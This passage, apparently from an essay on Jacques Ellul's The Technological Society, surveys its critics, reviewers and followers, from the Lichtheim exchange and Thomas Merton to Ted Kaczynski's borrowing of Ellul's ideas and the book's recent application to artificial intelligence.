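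Early research on elections found more modest effects. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, throughout the 1940 presidential campaign. The campaign converted few of them and mostly strengthened their existing preferences. This is evidence against the idea that propagandists can make people believe anything they like. It is weaker evidence against Ellul, who argued in his later book on propaganda that it hardens vague opinions into fixed ones, which people then defend as their own. On this account, propaganda has succeeded if a voter ends the campaign supporting the same party but no longer open to other views.

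Ellul's most original claim in this chapter is that the methods of different specialists converge on the same human being and together leave no part of life untouched, although nobody planned it. The teacher wants an educated child, the factory psychologist a calm worker and the advertiser a customer, and none of them sets out to control the whole person. Members of the finished society would be comfortable and have no wish to leave, so it would not resemble a concentration camp. The convergence is the weak point of the argument, because advertisers urge people to spend while teachers and clergy may urge them to save, and people who receive contradictory messages have some room to choose.

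### How literally to take the examples

Ellul's shorter examples in this chapter have harmed his reputation the most. He says that jazz sounds like freedom but enslaves its listeners. He argues that progressive schools, such as those of the Italian educator Maria Montessori, covertly adapt children to society, precisely because the children are happy there. He calls sport a product of the industrial city and says that factory workers are good at it because their work has already mechanized them. Matlack, who is generally sympathetic, says that at face value these are "wild assertions and rotten sociology".

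The claim about sport is the easiest to test, and it is half right. Abebe Bikila won the 1960 Olympic marathon in Rome, running barefoot. His Swedish coach had trained him by modern methods, so Ellul was right that technique had entered sport. But Bikila grew up in the Ethiopian countryside, which shows that technique could also shape athletes who had not been industrial workers. The claim about Montessori schools is harder to test, because Ellul counts the children's contentment as evidence of their submission and could have counted misery as evidence too.

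Some readers think Ellul exaggerated on purpose. The translator, John Wilkinson, said in an interview that Ellul "reduces, for admirably dialectical clarity, everything ad absurdum". Katherine Temple argued in "The Sociology of Jacques Ellul" (1980) that he describes society as already machine-like only to show where it will probably end up if nothing changes. Ellul's foreword gives this reading some support. He calls his account an extrapolation and says it "never represents more than a probability".

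But Ellul writes about jazz and sport in the present tense, as things he has observed, and says at the start of chapter 3 that facts are the foundation of his inquiry. Matlack finds it hard to tell whether a given passage draws out the logic of technique or describes society as it is, and suggests that this may be the book's worst weakness. If the passages are caricature, as the defence holds, they cannot give Ellul the evidence he needs that technique has already reached every field. Vocational guidance and expert government are better evidence, because there he describes a process that readers can check for themselves.

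### The forecasts for the year 2000

In the final chapter, Ellul criticizes scientists' predictions from *L'Express* as exaggerated. He rates their critical ability as "null" because they never asked how society would get to the world they foresaw.

Ellul was summarizing what the scientists expected, but later writers have sometimes credited him with the predictions. Katina Michael and M. G. Michael, for example, write in an abstract indexed by ScienceGate that Ellul "predicted the use of 'electronic banks'" and foresaw a union of human and machine.

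Ellul asked a good question, but his answer, that only a totalitarian dictatorship could bring such a world about, has held up less well. Matlack notes that the forecasts were gross exaggerations but that artificial reproduction and genetic engineering have moved some way in the predicted direction. This happened without a dictator. The first child conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978, and the method spread because couples who wanted children asked for it, often at their own expense. Ellul's chapter 5 offers a better explanation, that people come to want what the technical society can supply, which leaves little reason for a dictatorship to force it on them.

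Elwell extends this second line of thought to the present, arguing that internet tracking, facial recognition and large collections of data strengthen the organizations that already try to influence what people buy and believe. He expects general artificial intelligence to strengthen them further. He thinks Ellul's version of Weber's theory "has held up well" over sixty years. He reports that yearly citations of *The Technological Society* rose from 98 in 1989 to 352 in 2020, but warns that some may be passing references to technological determinism.

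His verdict deserves some weight because he set out to examine how accurate Ellul's predictions were. But he worked mainly from Ellul's own books and deliberately left out most of the commentary, so he doesn't weigh Ellul against his critics. He also credits Ellul with identifying the direction of change and its probable effects on "the indefinite future", but a forecast without a date is difficult to refute. Ellul was more often wrong where he was more specific, as he was about planning and dictatorship.

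## Reviewers, critics and followers since 1962

Americans began arguing about Ellul two years before his book appeared in English. In March 1962, the editors of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* brought about two dozen experts to the Center in Santa Barbara for a week to discuss what technology means for human affairs. Ellul did not attend, but he sent a long paper summarizing *La Technique*. The editor of the conference papers wrote that people had to put technology "in the control of reason". According to Matlack, Ellul conceded in his paper that people might govern a particular machine but denied that they could still govern technique as a whole.

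Walter Ong, a Jesuit priest and professor of English, agreed with much of the paper but complained that Ellul "makes technology a Frankenstein's monster". Gerard Piel criticized little except the breadth of the concept. Robert Watson-Watt, the Scottish pioneer of radar, blamed Ellul's pessimism on "a diet of printed paper" and said that he himself had grown up on wood shavings and brass filings. This joke about Ellul's background pointed to a real gap, since Ellul wrote so little about engineers, but it did not answer his argument. Most of the others took no side. Mitcham, in his chapter of the volume by Jerónimo and colleagues, says they simply argued that scholars should pay more attention to technology.

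### The reviews of 1964 and 1965

The sociologist Robert K. Merton recommended the book in his foreword, with some reserve. He called it a "comprehensive and forceful social philosophy", denied that it was a Luddite tract, and said that Ellul avoided the clichés of technophobes "for the most part". He also described a civilization that seeks "continually improved means to carelessly examined ends". This is milder than Ellul's thesis, because people can start to examine their ends carefully, and Ellul doubted that their conclusions would make any difference.

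The first reviewers disagreed mainly about how seriously to take Ellul's alarm. Harold Fruchtbaum, a Harvard librarian, wrote in *Library Journal* that many of its readers would dislike the book but would have to reckon with it. The political scientist Harry Howe Ransom presented it as a vivid warning in the *Saturday Review*. Arnold Beichman, a labour journalist, called it "a disturbing book" in the *Christian Science Monitor* because of its intemperate language and "flawed reasoning".

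The anonymous reviewer for Kirkus Reviews (1964) called the book a "unique achievement" that would shake readers out of their complacency, but regretted that Ellul reduced so much to technique and never answered well-known opponents such as the psychologist B. F. Skinner. The second complaint is a good one, because Skinner openly proposed to improve society by conditioning people's behaviour. He would have welcomed much of what Ellul feared, and Ellul needed to explain why Skinner was wrong.

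Few of these reviewers tested the book as sociology. Mitcham finds only one serious attempt, Theobald's review in *The Nation*. A later reviewer, writing about the paperback in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, complained that a personal philosophy dominated what was supposed to be a sociological work.

### The exchange with Lichtheim

George Lichtheim, a historian of Marxism, wrote the most hostile review, which *The New York Review of Books* published on 19 November 1964. Ellul sent the editors a list of seven errors. They printed it the following March with Lichtheim's answer. The exchange shows how little the two men agreed on what counted as evidence.

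Lichtheim wrote that Ellul provided "no factual information" and referred casually to only a few authors. Ellul replied that he had picked chapter 4 at random and found 41 facts analysed in it. He also counted 198 modern authors quoted in the text and 275 books in the bibliography, all of which he said he had used.

Ellul's next four points concerned history. Lichtheim had objected to his statement that scholasticism was the only new intellectual technique of the Middle Ages, because the period produced many useful inventions. Ellul replied that he discussed those inventions two pages later. Lichtheim had found the account of the industrial revolution on page 25 "extremely odd", but Ellul answered that the page only briefly sketched technique in various societies, and that he had already said he was not writing a history of technology. Ellul also said that Lichtheim had mistaken his statement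 that technical progress was "a function of bourgeois money" for his whole explanation, although he had analysed eight factors. Finally, he denied that any sentence in the book supported the claim that medieval peasants were happier than people today.

Lastly, Lichtheim had quoted the French sociologist Georges Friedmann's remark that "our world is technical" and could not see what Ellul had added. Ellul challenged him to find any earlier sociological analysis of the characteristics of technique or of its relation to the state.

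Lichtheim discussed hardly any of this in detail. He said he had given page references wherever Ellul had gone "completely off the rails", and he referred doubtful readers to Ellul's remarks on Fourastié to check the point about the peasants. He said it was his considered opinion, shared by at least one prominent sociologist, that the book was "a tissue of twaddle".

Ellul was right that the book contained facts and sources. But a count of authors shows only that he had read widely, and a critic could accept all 41 facts and still ask whether they were typical. His challenge about originality was rash. Max Weber had argued decades earlier that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to other forms of administration, and had compared it to a machine. The American sociologist George Ritzer, in another chapter of the volume by Jerónimo and colleagues, criticizes Ellul for not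 discussing Weber at all, although their ideas had so much in common. Lichtheim could have made this argument in his reply, and it would have been more damaging than the insult.

### Critics of the later 1960s

Later critics discussed the argument more fully. Charles Silberman, a journalist at *Fortune*, devoted part of *The Myths of Automation* (1966) to what he called Ellul's "technical take-over", which he found distorted and inconsistent. He was writing when many Americans expected computers to abolish most work. The Center itself had circulated a paper, "The Triple Revolution", that predicted an almost unlimited capacity to produce goods. Silberman thought such forecasts far exceeded what machines were doing in factories.

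The political scientist Victor Ferkiss argued in *Technological Man* (1969) that the new kind of human being whom both enthusiasts and pessimists described did not yet exist. He thought the people in charge still had the habits and interests of an older commercial society and were handling their new powers badly. If he was right, the problem was that people who understood technology had too little deliberate control over it, and better institutions might give them more. Ellul would have answered that those institutions would also consist of techniques.

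Emmanuel Mesthene, who directed the Harvard University Program on Technology and Society, dismissed Ellul as a contributor to the "pessimistic literature about technology". IBM funded the program, which ran from 1964 to 1972, with a $10 million grant. As a computer manufacturer, IBM had an interest in a favorable view of technology, though this does not make Mesthene wrong. His staff were less dismissive and in 1970 published a fairly neutral summary of *The Technological Society*, but they argued in the accompanying text that Ellul's position was not especially rational.

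The civil engineer Samuel Florman called opposition to technology "the new myth" in 1972, and in 1973 the computer scientist Thomas Donnelly defended technology in *The Christian Century*, where Ellul had explained his method in 1970. But by then Ellul had academic readers who took him seriously. Denis Goulet drew on him in *The Cruel Choice* (1971), a critique of how rich countries planned the development of poor ones. The first articles about Ellul in philosophy and social science journals also appeared in 1971.

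### How the book stayed in print

Knopf sold almost 3,000 copies of *The Technological Society* in its first year, a modest number for a book that has remained in print ever since. The paperback was out by 1967. Ellul thought Americans took to the book because it described what they were already living through. Mitcham finds this explanation insufficient, because many other books did the same and most disappeared. He credits the people who promoted Ellul's book.

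The Center's staff took up the book first, mentioning Ellul or technology in nearly every issue of their magazine, the *Center Diary*, between 1963 and 1967. They held a second conference in 1965, published pamphlets and wrote about the book elsewhere. The successor magazine had a circulation of more than 50,000 and repeatedly covered technology until the early 1970s. Within ten years of the book's publication, editors had also reprinted extracts from it in more than a dozen anthologies.

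The second group was Protestants on the left, many of whom had worked in the civil rights movement. Jim Holloway, who taught philosophy and religion at Berea College in Kentucky, edited a journal called *Katallagete*, Greek for "be reconciled". He saw racism and technology as the same kind of demonic possession, and believed that only reconciliation in Christ could free people from it. In 1970 he devoted a special issue to Ellul and then turned it into the first book about him, with essays by writers including Lasch and the black writer Julius Lester. Ellul's theology appealed to these readers because he refused to identify Christianity with any worldly power, including that of the churches.

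Opponents of the Vietnam War found in Ellul an explanation of why the usual democratic means had failed to stop it. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, was known for managing the war by operations research, the mathematical study of how to use resources most effectively. He seemed to many of them an ideal example of a man who had perfected the means and stopped asking about the purpose. Winner, then a graduate student, told Mitcham that Ellul was "especially good at denying anyone an intellectual or political safe haven".

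Mitcham's explanation is convincing for the first decade. For later years he relies largely on what Winner and other longtime readers of Ellul told him in 2011. They could explain how the book had reached people like themselves, but not how many such people there were. The Center's campaign also ended long before the sales did. University courses probably account for many of the later copies, since a cheap paperback and a dozen anthologies would have made the book easy to assign, but there are no figures to confirm this.

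### The monk Thomas Merton

Thomas Merton was a Trappist monk in Kentucky and one of the best-known Catholic writers in America. His friend Ping Ferry, the Center's officer, sent him the printed book in late October 1964. Merton called it "full of firecrackers" in his journal and recommended it to a theologian advising the Second Vatican Council, where bishops were preparing a statement on the Church and the modern world.

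A few days later, Merton hosted a retreat for thirteen peace activists, including the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, the veteran pacifist A. J. Muste and the Mennonite theologian John Howard Yoder. Oyer (2016), in *Jacques Ellul's Influence on Thomas Merton*, found that the first eight of the ten points in Merton's preparatory notes dealt with technology. In one, Merton observed that no technology of peace was comparable to that of war and wondered whether there could be "an alternative technical complex". Ellul would hardly have approved of another proposal to remedy the effects of technique with more technique.

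Merton applied the book to Vietnam. In a 1965 letter quoted in Thompson's *Full of Firecrackers*, he blamed American policy on "the blind obsession with mechanical efficiency". He thought the Americans were determined to make the war machine work whether or not the results were useful. This is a sharp description of the war, but it fits Winner's idea of reverse adaptation better than Ellul's automatism. Generals who keep using a failing method have changed their idea of success to suit their equipment, rather than adopting the most efficient method.

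His enthusiasm cooled within a week, when he wrote that Ellul was too pessimistic, though "not unreasonably so". While preparing a lecture for his novices in 1966, he copied out Ellul's claim that technology progresses "without decisive intervention by man", but wrote "(Debatable)" beside it and left it out of the lecture. He used another passage from the book but attributed it only to "an author", while he praised the American historian Lewis Mumford by name. Oyer suggests that the critical reviews may have influenced him, or that he had more faith than Ellul in people's freedom to resist. He still drew on Ellul's ideas throughout his later critical writing on war, ecology and computers, according to Thompson.

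### Devoted readers and a fading academic influence

By the later 1970s, Ellul's American followers were noticeable enough that Kirkus Reviews predicted "even Ellul partisans" might object to *The Betrayal of the West*, one of his angrier books. Any cult standing he has rests on such followers, who are mostly outside the universities and have kept his work in circulation through small journals, religious communities and a society that bears his name. *The Catholic Worker*, the newspaper of a Catholic movement that runs houses for the poor, printed a long article on technology in 2011 that quoted him extensively. In 2012, members of the movement held a gathering on "The Technological Question" at their farm in Dubuque, Iowa.

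An attempt to give Ellul a place in academia began in 1979, when Rustum Roy, a materials scientist who also led a house church, invited him to help edit the *Bulletin of Science, Technology, and Society*. Ellul accepted with pleasure. Roy wanted the journal to unite scholars with people working for social change. Four years later, he reported that subscriptions were still low and that the publisher was giving up the journal.

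By 2013, Mitcham judged Ellul's influence on professional studies of technology to be "largely dead", in France as well as America. He blamed the success of scholars who study the social construction of particular technologies. Ritzer had drawn on Weber to analyse the spread of fast-food methods to other businesses. He found Ellul's idea of technique useful for that subject, but thought that the general theory had "not worn well". Doug Hill, an admirer, wrote in The Society Pages that Ellul's style "won him no friends in the academy", because he was indignant, rarely qualified a statement and had no interest in scholarly convention.

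Academics still mention Ellul more than they use his method. The rising citation counts that Elwell reports seem to contradict Mitcham, but some of those citations may be passing references. Mitcham himself noticed that standard introductions to the philosophy of technology still mention Ellul, if only to dismiss him.

### What Kaczynski took from Ellul

Ellul's most notorious reader was Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 others with bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* jointly published his manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", in September 1995. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, concluded from Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters that his critique of technology came mainly from Ellul. Fleming was testing the view, held by many commentators, that Kaczynski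 was an environmentalist.

Kaczynski most clearly resembles Ellul in his description of the "system" he wanted to destroy. It was about as broad as Ellul's *technique*, including techniques of advertising and management as well as machines. He also thought competition between nations drives technological development. But his account of human nature came from elsewhere. He believed people need to struggle for goals they can reach, and that modern life leaves them only substitutes such as hobbies and research. Fleming traces these ideas to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman.

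Kaczynski disagreed with Ellul on some points important to both of them. Ellul thought dictatorship suited technique. Kaczynski expected dictatorships to run industry badly, and suggested that they might be preferable because an inefficient system was more likely to collapse. The two men also corresponded, according to an essay by Stephen Hayward quoted in Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023). In a letter about one of Ellul's books on revolution, Kaczynski objected to the suggestion that people might master technology instead of getting rid of it, which he thought was a dangerous idea.

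Ellul and Kaczynski differed most on violence. Kaczynski, who mailed bombs to strangers, saw nature as a struggle for survival and wrote that "a significant amount of violence is a natural part of human life". He wanted a small, committed group to bring down the industrial system. The theologian David Gill, who has written on Ellul for many years, describes Ellul's view of the Christian life as nonviolent. In Ellul's *Anarchy and Christianity* (1988), anarchy begins with conscientious objection to society's demands, including military service. In later essays that Matlack discusses, Ellul proposed an "ethics of nonpower", in which people would agree not to do everything they could.

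Kaczynski may not have known much of this. Fleming reports that when he wrote the manifesto, he had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution but none on anarchism. He therefore knew Ellul's description of a closed world better than his reasons for hope. Someone who accepts that description and sees no use in laws or elections could decide that only destruction is left. But the activists at Merton's retreat had discussed the same book in 1964, and it strengthened their opposition to violence. They and Kaczynski reacted differently because of what they already believed, and because Kaczynski also wanted revenge, as he wrote in his journal in 1971.

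### The revival since 2024

Specialists have continued to meet to discuss Ellul. The volume by Jerónimo and colleagues came out of a 2011 conference in Lisbon, and another conference followed in Bordeaux in 2024, seventy years after *La Technique* and thirty years after Ellul's death. Two more volumes appeared in French in 2026. This revival is modest but notable in France, where he had received so little attention. Daniel Cérézuelle, a French student of Ellul, attributed the earlier neglect to the widespread belief in France that most social evils come from the pursuit of profit. People who believed this expected the state to cure those evils, but Ellul had told them that the state was part of the problem.

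Some of these writers, such as the Bordeaux political scientist Patrick Chastenet, who interviewed Ellul over many years, now apply his work to artificial intelligence. Ellul's 1954 argument was about methods, so it works best where AI is one more method, as when a company lets a program sort job applications because its competitors already do and nobody asks whether it should. Ellul later discussed the computers of his day, but he did not forecast machines with aims of their own.
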